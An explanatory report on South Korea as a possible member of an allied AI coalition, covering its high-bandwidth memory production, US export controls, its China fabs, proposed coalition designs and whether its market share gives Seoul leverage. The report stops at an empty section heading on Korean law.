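# South Korea as a member of an allied AI coalition: memory chips, China exposure and political reliability

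## Background: Korea's memory makers and the idea of an allied AI coalition

South Korea is home to Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, the two largest makers of computer memory in the world. Both make high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processors that train and run large AI models. Researchers have proposed that democratic states allied with the United States pool such assets and build the most advanced AI together, and several of their plans name South Korea as a member or possible member. Its memory chips are the first reason to include it, but there are doubts about its companies' factories and customers in China and about how steady its politics are.

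### Memory chips and the companies that make them

Memory chips hold the data that processors work on. DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) is fast working memory that stores each bit as a tiny electric charge and loses its contents when the power goes off. NAND flash is slower, but it traps the charge and so keeps its contents without power. It is used for storage in devices such as phones and data-centre drives. Manufacturers make both types on silicon wafers in extremely expensive factories called fabs. Solidigm, SK hynix's US subsidiary, planned to spend about $45 billion on two NAND plants in New York State but dropped the project on 4 December 2026, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026).

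An accelerator is a processor built for AI computation, such as one of Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). It performs many multiplications at once, so it must constantly fetch the model's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, from memory. Ordinary DRAM sits some distance away on the circuit board and connects through relatively few wires, so a fast accelerator that relied on it would sit idle much of the time. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) moves more data per second because its connections are shorter and more numerous. Its makers stack DRAM dies (the individual chips cut from a wafer), run vertical connections through the silicon and place the stack right beside the accelerator. Because HBM is a form of DRAM, making it well requires expertise in DRAM.

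An accelerator's processor and memory come from different companies. Nvidia designs accelerators but owns no fabs, so TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes the processor dies. Samsung, SK hynix and the American company Micron supply the HBM stacks. Samsung also has a contract-manufacturing business that competes with TSMC, but South Korea's importance in AI hardware comes from memory.

Those three memory companies dominate DRAM because a producer that stops investing seldom recovers. One maker's DRAM is a close substitute for another's, so producers compete on price, and each generation of chips needs a costlier fab than the last. Every few years supply exceeds demand and prices collapse. Samsung entered the business in 1983, when Japanese firms were taking the lead from American ones, and kept building through the slumps. The chip arms of Hyundai and LG merged in 1999 into what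 became Hynix, which survived a debt crisis with its creditors' support until the SK Group took control in 2012. Germany's Qimonda filed for insolvency in 2009, as did Japan's Elpida in 2012. Micron bought Elpida the following year. The main newcomer since then is a Chinese producer, ChangXin Memory Technologies.

Both Korean companies also make memory in China, in fabs that depend on foreign machines. *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026) reports that they are increasing equipment spending at their Chinese NAND plants through 2027. However, their future access to Western tools, much of which the US government decides, has become harder to predict.

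### How US export controls reach Korean companies

An export control is a legal requirement to obtain a government licence before sending listed goods or technology abroad. In 2022 the United States introduced sweeping export controls on advanced chip technology bound for China. An American company that wants to ship a listed chipmaking machine to a factory in China needs a licence, regardless of who owns the factory. SK hynix owns a NAND fab in Dalian, in north-east China, and US officials held up approval for the American tools it wanted to install there, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). The company describes the project as filling an empty cleanroom. Officials in Washington regard it as a possible expansion or upgrade, according to *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* (Nam, 2026).

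The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology. Without it, a foreign company could buy American machines, make chips with them at home and sell the chips to China. For the rule to apply, the item must be made with listed US technology or software, or in a plant whose key equipment was, and the type of item, its destination or its buyer must also be one the rule covers. Advanced fabs almost everywhere use some American tools, so the first condition is easy to meet. A memory chip that a Korean company makes in Korea and sells to a Chinese customer may therefore need a US licence. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) notes that versions of the rule also cover some chipmaking equipment made outside the United States.

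The US government can tighten these rules at short notice, and the changes affect Korean firms even when they are not the target. In November 2026 it sharply narrowed a fast track that chip manufacturers had used to process orders from designers in third countries through approved packaging companies. It wanted to stop Chinese buyers from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), a report in the Korean trade daily ETNews, describes the expected damage to Samsung's contract-manufacturing business and to Korean packaging firms.

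### What people mean by an allied AI coalition

In June 2026 the US government applied the same legal instrument to AI models. It ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to bar foreign nationals from its two most advanced systems, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the order. Less than two weeks before the order, the company had extended access to Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries (Winter-Levy, 2026, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*). The suspension gave allied governments a new reason to consider forming an AI coalition, an idea researchers had been working on for years.

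An allied AI coalition is a group of states that would jointly develop frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) or pool the chips, energy and rules needed for it. Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on AI supply chains, is an existing coalition of the second, looser kind. South Korea was one of its seven founding signatories, and the partnership had grown to 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). Its founding declaration is non-binding, according to a statement by Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, and it does not commit signatories to train a model together.

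Joint development is the more ambitious kind, and so far it exists only in proposals. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the US government, leading AI and chip companies, and allies that include South Korea. It is modelled on the F-35 fighter programme, in which the United States led, allies shared costs, and a country's tier determined its access to technology and its place in the queue for aircraft. Belfield expected the cost of a single frontier training run to reach $10–100 billion within a decade, with the computing cluster costing about ten times as much, and thought that sums in the hundreds of billions would strain even the largest companies. That part of the argument is now weaker, because five American technology companies will probably spend more than $700 billion between them in 2026, much of it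 on AI infrastructure, according to figures cited by Brookings. If American companies can pay for the clusters themselves, an ally's money matters less to Washington than things money cannot quickly buy, such as advanced memory.

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which its author calls work in progress, offers a more detailed design. Published by the research group Forethought, it includes a draft treaty for a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation of the 1960s. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, together with four countries essential to the chip supply chain: the Netherlands, Japan, Germany and South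 Korea. Members would agree to ban frontier training runs outside the project.

Other plans leave the United States out. Right after the June shutdown, Leicht (2026) proposed a project in *The Moonshot* that would cost roughly $500 billion over four years, with the European Union, Canada and Australia at its core and a standing invitation to Britain, Japan and South Korea. Leicht concedes that some readers will take the plan as proof that such a project is impossible. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* makes a similar case for a partnership of "bridge powers" and cites Airbus and CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, as precedents. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* would start with European states and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada, leaving South Korea out at first.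 Brookings proposes a narrower plan in which middle powers, with South Korea and Japan as co-anchors, would pool their strengths in industrial AI and robotics but keep buying American processors.

No group of governments appears to have begun a joint frontier project by early December 2026. At the end of October, Winter-Levy still listed pooled development of frontier models among the things some people argue for. The nearest efforts are smaller or of a different kind. AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* reports a September trial in which organisations in India, Australia and the United States trained shared models by exchanging only the models' weights (their trained parameters), not training data. The participants were institutions, not states. Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026) announced a competition, opened in February by the European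 Commission and its supercomputing partners, for one team to train a model of at least 400 billion parameters. That competition is multinational but confined to Europe.

### Why membership is disputed

One reason to admit a country to the coalition is that it can supply something the other members lack. Belfield lists the inputs to frontier AI as chips, talent, data and energy, and notes that the chip supply chain from Nvidia's designs to the American cloud companies runs largely through allied countries. Forethought gives the same reason for including South Korea among the founders, arguing that countries essential to chipmaking have hard power over AI development. It adds that such a country could threaten to withhold supplies from the United States or to sell to China.

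Each member also adds people and buildings that a foreign intelligence service can target. Belfield gives the example of Klaus Fuchs, the German-born physicist with British citizenship who passed atomic secrets from the Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union. How much this risk should count against South Korea depends on the project's design. Belfield would keep the project's clusters in the United States under American security services, so a Korean partner might supply components and money without holding the model. Forethought fears an American takeover of the project as well as theft, so it would place half the data centres outside the United States, encrypt the model's weights and distribute parts of them among the founding members. The quality of Korean counter-intelligence would matter much more under that plan.

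A member might also block decisions, though South Korea could do so alone only if the coalition ran on consensus. Belfield thinks consensus or ordinary voting would risk gridlock, and expects the US government to decide after consulting the other members, who could then only complain or leave. Forethought's proposal gives the United States 52% of the votes, enough to settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founding members. South Korea could therefore stop a major decision only if at least three other founders joined it, or if the opposing members held more than a third of the votes. The eight founders other than the United States would share 15% of the equity, less than 2% each if they split it evenly.

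Leicht worries more about members who leave. The United States could offer one member data centres and exemptions from export controls in return for abandoning the others. A project that had counted on that country's contribution would then be worse off than if the country had never joined. Leicht proposes that members irrevocably commit most of their resources in advance.

### South Korea between its ally and its largest market

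The United States and South Korea have had a mutual defence treaty since 1953, when the fighting in the Korean War stopped, and US troops remain in the country to deter North Korea. In a war, an American general would command the combined forces. The South Korean government wants to take over this command, known as operational control (OPCON), and is paying for the means to do it. The National Assembly has approved a record defence budget of 72.66 trillion won ($54.8 billion) for 2027, up 7.3% (Park, 2026, *Seoul passes record $55B defense budget amid North Korea threats, OPCON push*).

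South Korea's dependence on American protection gives it a strong motive to stay on good terms with a coalition led by the United States. The same dependence is an obstacle to joining a coalition without the United States, and Leicht doubts that South Korea would reliably join one, citing the need for security guarantees.

China has been South Korea's largest trading partner for most of the past two decades. Chanlett-Avery and Lee (2026), writing for the Asia Society, say President Lee Jae-myung's government has kept the US alliance steady while trying to reduce overdependence on it. The president's foreign trips in 2026 have included China as well as Japan and India. *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* (Lee 2026) recounts how the state-run *Global Times* urged Korean chipmakers to resist American pressure after the news about Dalian broke in November. Lee (2026) grants that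 Beijing has an interest in dividing the allies but thinks the newspaper's complaint has substance, because Washington wants Korean investment in the United States while restricting the Chinese plants whose revenue would help pay for it.

### Main events, 2022 to December 2026

- 2022: The United States proposes Chip 4, semiconductor consultations with Japan, Taiwan and South Korea.
- August 2022: The CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises chipmaking in the United States, becomes law.
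- October 2022: The US government introduces sweeping controls on advanced chip technology for China.
- 2023: The US Commerce Department widens SK hynix's standing permission to equip its Chinese fabs.
- 2 December 2024: The United States extends its China controls to HBM.
- 3 December 2024: President Yoon Suk-yeol declares martial law, and the National Assembly votes it down within hours.
- June 2025: South Korean voters elect Lee Jae-myung president.
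- 12 December 2025: South Korea signs the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington.
- End of 2025: Annual US licences replace SK hynix's standing permission, as Nam reports.
- June 2026: The US government cuts off foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, then relents.
- 4 December 2026: Solidigm drops its New York plans after US delays over tools for Dalian and a slowdown in the NAND market.

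## What Korean HBM contributes to AI computing

Samsung and SK hynix together earn about four-fifths of the world's HBM revenue, and almost every large data-centre accelerator depends on HBM. How much a coalition would lose without the two companies depends on how well accelerators work with less memory and how much HBM Micron, the only other large supplier, could make.

### Why memory limits AI models

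A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of one) at a time. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, distinguish two phases. During prefill, the accelerator processes all the tokens of the user's prompt together, so it performs many calculations with each parameter it fetches from memory. During decode, it generates the answer and must finish each token before starting the next. For each one, it must reread the model's active weights (the parameters it uses for that token), and for a single user it performs only a couple of operations with each weight, so its arithmetic units spend most of their time waiting for data.

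Decode speed therefore has a ceiling:

steps per second ≤ total memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per step

A dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, must read 400 GB at each step if it has 400 billion parameters stored at one byte each. The GPUs in Nvidia's GB300 system each read up to 8 TB per second, so eight of them read up to 64 TB per second, enough for at most 160 steps. Doubling the bandwidth would double that limit, but faster arithmetic would not raise it. Chip designers have found arithmetic speed much easier to improve than memory bandwidth. Between 2012 and 2022, by Ma and Patterson's figures, the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold and their memory bandwidth only 17-fold.

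Real systems fall short of the ceiling. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports tests of four Nvidia GPUs running small models (seven to eight billion parameters) for one user at a time. The L4, a cheap GPU, reached about 81% of its peak bandwidth. The H100 has eleven times the L4's bandwidth but reached only 27% of its peak. Extra bandwidth therefore speeds up small models less than the formula suggests. With a 400-billion-parameter model, each GPU reads more data per step, so fixed delays should matter less, though the eight GPUs also lose time exchanging data.

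Providers of large models usually batch many users' requests, so that reading the weights once produces a token for each user. The accelerator must also read a separate key-value cache for each conversation, which stores intermediate results for all the tokens so far. *BOOST* (2026) puts the weights of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, at 670 GB and its cache at 1 GB per user with a context of 32,000 tokens. If the 400-billion-parameter model needed the same cache per user, the ceilings would be as follows.

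| Users in the batch | Data read per step | Steps per second | Tokens per second, all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 401 GB | 160 | 160 |
| 100 | 500 GB | 128 | 12,800 |
| 1,000 | 1,400 GB | 46 | 45,700 |

Going from one user to 100 multiplies total output by 80 and slows each user by a fifth. Going from 100 to 1,000 multiplies output by less than four, because the accelerators spend most of their time reading caches. The caches also take up memory. Nvidia lists 372 GB for each pair of GPUs in its GB200 system, or about 1,490 GB for eight, so 1,000 such conversations would nearly fill that memory. DeepSeek designed its cache to be compact, and many dense models would run out of memory sooner. Batching uses bandwidth far more efficiently but requires capacity, and HBM has to supply both.

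Many leading models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token. This reduces how much the accelerators must read from memory to serve a single user. In a large batch, though, different tokens use different experts, so the accelerators still read most of the weights, and they must hold all of them in memory.

Training is closer to prefill. The accelerators work on many tokens at once, so arithmetic is usually the limit, as *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026) also notes. Training still needs a lot of memory. A common method uses about 16 bytes per parameter to store the weight, the gradient (the direction in which to adjust it) and running averages of past gradients. For 400 billion parameters that comes to 6.4 TB, enough to fill 35 GB200 GPUs before counting other intermediate results. Frontier developers have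 far more GPUs than that, but if each had less memory, they would have to split the model more finely and spend more time moving data. Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, also has the model generate many attempts at each task, which is decode work. If a coalition trained a model and then served it to every member state, a memory shortage would affect serving the most.

Engineers have tried to do without HBM. SRAM, memory built into the processor die, is faster but takes up much more silicon per bit. Cerebras and Groq designed accelerators that used only SRAM, but according to Ma and Patterson, both later had to add external DRAM because language models became too large. Nvidia now offers racks of Groq processors to run alongside its own HBM-equipped GPUs. Another proposal, high-bandwidth flash, stacks NAND dies the way HBM stacks DRAM and would hold about ten times as much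 as HBM. Flash wears out with repeated writing, so it could store a model's weights but not the constantly changing cache. SK hynix is one of the companies developing it.

### How manufacturers make HBM

Making HBM adds a long series of steps to ordinary DRAM production.

1. The manufacturer makes DRAM dies on silicon wafers, leaving room for vertical connections.
2. It etches thousands of narrow holes into the silicon and fills them with metal. These through-silicon vias carry data and power between layers.
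3. It grinds the wafers down from the back until the vias show. The whole stack can be no more than 775 micrometres tall, about the thickness of one ordinary wafer. In a stack of 16 DRAM dies, each layer gets roughly 45 micrometres, joint included.
4. It makes or buys a base die, the logic chip at the bottom that passes data between the memory and the processor. Samsung makes its own HBM4 base die in a 4-nanometre process, and SK hynix buys its base dies from TSMC.
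5. It stacks the DRAM dies on the base die and bonds them through tiny solder bumps. SK hynix melts the joints together and then fills the gaps with a liquid compound, a method called mass reflow moulded underfill. Samsung presses the dies together with an insulating film between them.
6. A packaging company, most often TSMC, mounts the finished stacks beside the processor on an interposer, a base layer with very fine wiring. Even after Korea has supplied the memory, an Nvidia accelerator usually still depends on Taiwan.

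Yield, the share of units that work, falls at several of these steps. A new DRAM process produces many faulty dies at first. Samsung accepted that risk when it used its newest process, 1c, for HBM4, according to 박 (2026), *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*. Its competitors began HBM4 with the older 1b process they already used for HBM3E.

Small failure rates compound when memory dies are stacked. If each layer had a 99% chance of working and one bad layer spoiled the stack, 92% of 8-high stacks would work, 89% of 12-high stacks and 85% of 16-high stacks. At 97% per layer, the figures would be 78%, 69% and 61%. These per-layer rates are illustrative because manufacturers keep their real ones secret. Manufacturers also test dies before stacking to remove bad ones. Faults in the last step, when the memory is joined to the processor, are the most expensive because they can waste the processor and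 all its memory.

Taller stacks are also harder to cool. In August, Nvidia asked Samsung and SK hynix to supply a larger share of HBM4 as 8-high stacks. *Nvidia shifts HBM4 mix toward 8-high as memory supply stays tight* (Wang, 2026) lists heat, packaging yields and scarce supply as the reasons. An 8-high stack holds a third less memory than a 12-high stack made with the same dies, so the same supply of good dies would equip 50% more accelerators.

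The price of HBM reflects how hard it is to make. According to Ma and Patterson, a gigabyte of HBM cost 35% more in 2025 than in 2023, while the price of a gigabyte of ordinary DDR4 memory fell by almost half between 2022 and 2025. They also report that DRAM makers now need more than ten years to quadruple the capacity of a single die, which used to take three to six. More of the growth in capacity therefore has to come from stacking dies, which depends heavily on the bonding method. Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix pushes hybrid bonding HBM5 as AI memory hits 775-micron ceiling* reports that SK hynix will keep its present method through Nvidia's Rubin generation. Hybrid bonding, which makes stacks shorter by joining copper directly to copper without solder, would come with HBM5.

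### HBM3E, HBM4 and HBM4E

HBM3E is the fifth generation of HBM and HBM4 the sixth. JEDEC, the industry's standards body, published the HBM4 standard in April 2025, according to Siemens's design guide (2026). The main change is a wider connection, with 2,048 data connections per stack instead of 1,024. Each HBM3E connection carries up to about 9.8 gigabits per second, which gives the stack 1.25 TB per second. Flaherty reports in *HBM4 standard doubles channel count for AI boost* that an HBM4 stack carries 2 TB per second at the standard's 8 gigabits per second per connection.

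Manufacturers have already exceeded the speed set by the HBM4 standard. Samsung's HBM4 runs at 11.7 gigabits per second per pin, or about 3 TB per second for each stack. Capacity has also grown, from 36 GB in a 12-high stack of HBM3E to the 64 GB that the HBM4 standard allows in a 16-high stack.

Rubin is Nvidia's first GPU with HBM4. The table compares it with the GPU in the GB200, from the preceding Blackwell generation.

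| | Blackwell (GB200) | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Memory type | HBM3E | HBM4 |
| Memory per GPU | 186 GB | 288 GB |
| Bandwidth per GPU | 8 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s |
| Ceiling for the 400-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, one user | 160 steps/s | 384 steps/s |

*Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (Amir, 2026) reported at the end of October that Nvidia had cut Rubin's stated bandwidth from 22 to 19.2 TB per second. The total for the eight-GPU server version fell further, from 176 to 130 TB per second, according to PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*. With eight stacks on each GPU, the main version now needs about 9.4 gigabits per second on each connection instead of 10.7. Samsung's advertised speed is comfortably above both. The lower target probably makes it easier for Nvidia to use slower stacks and so to buy from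 more than one supplier, although this is an inference from the numbers.

HBM4E, the seventh generation of HBM, is still at the sample stage, and Samsung sent its first samples to customers in May 2026. Nvidia had planned to use 12-high HBM4E in Rubin Ultra, due in the second half of 2027, with up to 1 TB of memory on each GPU. By August it was testing samples with as little as 192 or 256 GB, less than the current Rubin. Nvidia feared a shortage of HBM4E and doubted the yield of 12-high stacks, according to 권 (2026), in *HBM 부족에 엔비디아도 사양 조정…'루빈 울트라' 메모리 축소 검토*. Some of the samples used 8-high stacks or went back to HBM4. Two months later, Samsung and SK hynix aimed to start volume shipments of 8-high HBM4 to Nvidia in the second quarter of 2027, according to Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix eye 2Q27 shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia*. Nvidia has not settled Rubin Ultra's specification,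 but it is already designing around the memory that Korean companies can deliver.

### Who supplies the world's HBM and DRAM

Market shares differ according to what the analyst counts, and revenue, value of exports and bits shipped can each give a different leader.

| Measure | SK hynix | Samsung | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM revenue, second quarter of 2026 (Counterpoint) | 50% | 33% | 18% |
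| HBM revenue, third quarter of 2026 (Bernstein estimate) | $7.6 billion | $8.7 billion | no estimate |
| All DRAM revenue, third quarter of 2026 (TrendForce) | 28.7% | 37.8% | 20.6% |
| HBM bits shipped, 2027 (UBS forecast) | 39% | 41% | at most 20% |

*Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026) reports second-quarter figures from Counterpoint Research that show Samsung catching up fast. A year earlier, Samsung had 15% of HBM revenue and SK hynix had 64%. Their combined share has hardly moved, from 79% to a little over 80% (the second-quarter shares add up to 101% because of rounding). Samsung has mostly taken business from SK hynix, so a change of leader would not by itself mean that the world depends much more or less on South Korea.

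Bernstein, an American investment bank, estimates that Samsung overtook SK hynix in HBM revenue in the third quarter (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). It used Korean export statistics by province, since Samsung packages its HBM in South Chungcheong and SK hynix produces in North Chungcheong and Gyeonggi. This method is indirect. It counts goods as they leave the country, so a large shipment in the last days of a quarter can affect the result, and exports from SK hynix's provinces nearly doubled in September. Bernstein made the estimate before either company had published its final results for the quarter.

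Counterpoint expects Samsung to become the largest HBM supplier in 2027. *Samsung could become HBM market share leader in 2027* (Chen, 2026) reports that market watchers also expect it to produce more 1c DRAM for HBM4 and to charge more for the product. UBS, a Swiss bank, forecasts that Samsung will lead by two percentage points in bits shipped that year, but a bad quarter could easily erase that lead.

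The Korean companies earned two-thirds of the wider DRAM market's third-quarter revenue, which reached $192.6 billion according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). Micron ranked third. Counterpoint put the Chinese producer ChangXin Memory Technologies at 9%, according to ifeng's *全球DRAM市场营收同比暴增369%* (2026). ChangXin is also trying to make HBM, which bears on the question of what allies can keep from China.

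Bernstein estimates that HBM brought in only about 12% of Samsung's DRAM revenue in the third quarter and 14% of SK hynix's. AI data centres also buy ordinary DRAM. Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack holds 20.7 TB of HBM4 for its 72 GPUs and up to 54 TB of LPDDR5X, a low-power type of DRAM, for its central processors. South Korea's contribution to a coalition would therefore include large amounts of conventional memory, which is often left out of the argument about HBM.

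### SK hynix's HBM4 delay

SK hynix was Nvidia's main supplier of HBM3 and HBM3E, but Samsung shipped HBM4 in volume first, in February 2026. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, said in June that SK hynix had had trouble aligning HBM4's data signals. Nvidia's Rubin processor has to read more than 2,000 connections at the right instant, and each bit lasts about a tenth of a billionth of a second, so signals that arrive slightly early or late cause errors. The problem held up customers' qualification tests, and TrendForce expected full mass production to slip to the third quarter. In the meantime, SK hynix moved some capacity to ordinary server and low-power DRAM.

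The company has since recovered at least part of the lost time. It began volume shipments of 12-layer HBM4 to Nvidia at the end of June, according to *SK Hynix reportedly starts Nvidia HBM4 shipments ahead of September ramp* (Wang, 2026). The jump in September exports is consistent with that report.

It is unclear how fast SK hynix will expand HBM production. *SK海力士HBM4后道设备订单推迟至明年，扩产节奏低于预期* (张) reports that the company has postponed some orders for HBM4 stacking and packaging equipment until 2027. Some investors suspect further technical trouble. An analyst at the Korean broker Daishin Securities calls the worry excessive and the problems solvable, and SK hynix has already delivered samples of 16-layer HBM4. The price of ordinary DRAM may instead explain the delay. SK hynix plans to use the first new capacity at its Yongin site for conventional memory, which has become very profitable. If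 that is the main reason, HBM is scarce partly because Korean companies can profit from making conventional memory instead.

Nvidia's timetable makes the delay harder to interpret, because the company has little use for HBM4 until the rest of the accelerator is ready. Nvidia says on its website that Vera Rubin is in full production, but *엔비디아 루빈 공급망 '이중 병목'설…삼성·SK HBM4에 두산 기판 소재까지* (이, 2026) reports that large-volume shipments may slip to the first half of 2027. Industry sources blame HBM supply and poor yields of the substrate, the board that carries the chip package.

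### How many accelerators Micron could equip alone

If Korean supply stopped and the coalition's chip designers could buy HBM only from Micron, Micron could supply enough for about 18 of every 100 accelerators now built. This estimate is based on Counterpoint's figure that Micron earns 18% of HBM revenue. It assumes that a dollar buys the same amount of HBM from every supplier and that each accelerator keeps its present memory.

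Nvidia and Noetra are setting up a national AI data centre in Japan with 27,500 Rubin GPUs. Each GPU uses eight stacks of HBM4, so the centre needs 220,000 stacks. If every buyer received only 18% of its planned memory, the project could equip just under 5,000 GPUs.

The assumption that revenue tracks volume is only roughly true. New HBM4 costs more than HBM3E, so a supplier that sells more of the older product ships more memory per dollar of revenue. In September, Samsung's HBM exports were worth about four times as much per kilogram as SK hynix's. This does not mean Samsung's prices were four times as high, but it shows how much two suppliers' products can differ. Micron's share by volume would be about 23% if its HBM sold for 20% less than the market average, and about 15% if it sold for 20% more. UBS's forecast is a useful check because it counts bits, and it leaves at most 20% of the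 2027 market for Micron and any other suppliers.

Chip designers would adapt by putting less memory on each GPU. With 192 GB, as in some of Nvidia's Rubin Ultra samples, instead of 288 GB, the same memory supply would equip 27 of every 100 accelerators. Each would handle fewer conversations at once, and operators would have to spread large models over more of them. Micron could also convert ordinary DRAM lines to HBM. It has enough wafers, since its DRAM revenue in the third quarter was about twice what all three companies together probably earned from HBM. But it would need more stacking equipment, the additional output would have to pass customers' tests, and the conversion would leave less memory for servers, phones and cars. The estimate of one accelerator in five therefore applies to the period soon after a cut-off, and the loss would shrink over the following years.

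Even Micron makes most of its memory in Asia. It makes less than 2% in the United States, according to CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, and its main DRAM fabs are in Taiwan and Japan. Relying on Micron would reduce American dependence on South Korea but move little of the production to the United States.

### The 2026 shortage and why new fabs take years

No supplier has much spare capacity to fill a gap. Third-quarter DRAM revenue was almost five times that of a year earlier, mostly because of higher prices, and Counterpoint estimated that bits shipped grew by only about 4%. TrendForce expects overall DRAM contract prices, including HBM, to rise by another 15–20% in the fourth quarter. Long-term agreements limit the increases by capping prices on nearly half of what customers buy.

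Demand from AI data centres is the main cause. CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* projects that they will take about 70% of world memory output in 2026; another study by the think tank gives a range of 50–70%. HBM also takes nearly three times as much wafer area per bit as DDR5, the current standard for servers and PCs, according to AI CERTs, a training company, and Micron has given a similar ratio. When a manufacturer switches a wafer from ordinary memory to HBM, it therefore produces far fewer bits.

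Demand for ordinary memory has also risen. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, use central processors more heavily. Counterpoint finds that cloud operators used to install four GPUs for every central processor and now install about two. Each central processor in a Vera Rubin rack can have up to 1.5 TB of its own memory. IDC (2026), another market research firm, also blames the manufacturers, saying they have deliberately put profitability ahead of volume.

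On 1 October 2025 Samsung and SK signed letters of intent with the American developer OpenAI to supply memory for Stargate, its data-centre programme. OpenAI's target was 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, which press estimates put at about 40% of world output at the time. Buying that much would have strained the entire industry, but the letters did not oblige OpenAI to buy, so the figure shows how much it thought it might need rather than how much it ordered.

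The largest cloud companies can pay the higher prices and secure future supply through multi-year contracts, which is harder for smaller companies, universities and governments. A government-backed AI project without such a contract could have the money for accelerators and still have to wait for memory. South Korea's government probably could not get an ally supplied sooner, because those contracts commit the memory makers' output in advance.

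New memory capacity takes years to add, and money only partly shortens the wait. CSIS puts the cost of a memory fab at $15–20 billion. CIGI's *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone* estimates that a company needs at least two years to build and equip one. The company must build a cleanroom with extremely stable air, power and water, then install machines from a handful of suppliers. Some of these machines take more than 18 months to arrive. Engineers then have to raise yields. For HBM, the company also needs a stacking line and each customer's approval. Manufacturers also hesitate to start building because a fab ordered during a shortage may open during a glut.

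Counterpoint does not expect the main new fabs to start production until 2028. Micron is building two in Idaho that will open in 2027 at the earliest. Samsung and SK hynix plan to spend more than $500 billion on new facilities in South Korea. SK hynix wants to double its memory capacity within five years, but its chief executive has warned that demand will still exceed supply in 2030. The American programme is slower still. With federal support, Micron hopes to raise the share of its memory made in the United States to 10% over the next decade.

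## Whether market dominance gives Seoul leverage

A large market share gives a country leverage only if the country can change another party's conduct by threatening to withhold the product, and can withstand the consequences of doing so. A halt in Korean HBM would badly hurt American chip designers, and Korean law gives the government ways to order one. But the United States could retaliate through trade, chipmaking tools and defence. Seoul is therefore better placed to resist American demands than to make its own.

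### From market share to leverage

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) that a government's threat to interrupt trade carries weight when its partner would find that trade harder to replace than the threatening country would. According to the Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025), David Yang and Ernest Liu recently tested Hirschman's predictions on modern data and found that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest.

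*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) looks at whole networks instead of pairs of countries. Some networks run through a few hubs that are hard to avoid. One such hub is SWIFT, the Belgian-based system that banks use to send payment instructions, which served about 11,000 institutions by 2016. A government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or shut others out. Farrell and Newman call these the panopticon effect and the chokepoint effect. To do either, the government also needs laws and agencies that can compel the hub's operators. If the hubs lie in several countries, those governments may have to act together.

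HBM fits this account only partly. Banks joined SWIFT, and stay, because other banks use it, but Nvidia gains nothing when another chip designer buys from the same memory maker. Korean producers hold their position because HBM is expensive and difficult to make, which a determined rival can overcome with time. Farrell and Newman treat dependence on a foreign supplier as a separate, older source of power, and that describes HBM better. American chipmaking tools are closer to a true chokepoint, because almost every advanced fab needs them.

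Taken together, these accounts suggest five conditions for leverage:

1. A few companies under one government's authority make most of the product.
2. Buyers cannot replace it before the shortage hurts them.
3. The government can direct those companies.
4. The country can bear the cost of withholding the product.
5. The target has no stronger threat to make in return.

HBM meets the first condition, since Samsung and SK hynix earn about four-fifths of the world's HBM revenue. But they are rivals, and either would gain if the other stopped shipping, so a cut-off would work only if the government made it binding on both companies.

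It also meets the second for a while, since Micron could at first replace only a small part of the Korean supply. But Korean companies do not own the HBM standard, which any capable manufacturer may use. CSIS's *Export Nation or Ecosystem Power* warns that an exporter without control of interfaces and standards is "ultimately substitutable". A threat would give buyers a reason to pay for substitutes sooner.

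Ordinary DRAM is easier to replace than HBM. Apple and Tesla are already seeking alternative suppliers, and American technology companies have shown interest in China's ChangXin, as Li reports in *Samsung's HBM4 supply lock-in exposes limits of China's CXMT* (2026). If Seoul extended a threat from HBM to all memory, it might drive American buyers to a Chinese competitor.

### What Korean law lets the government do

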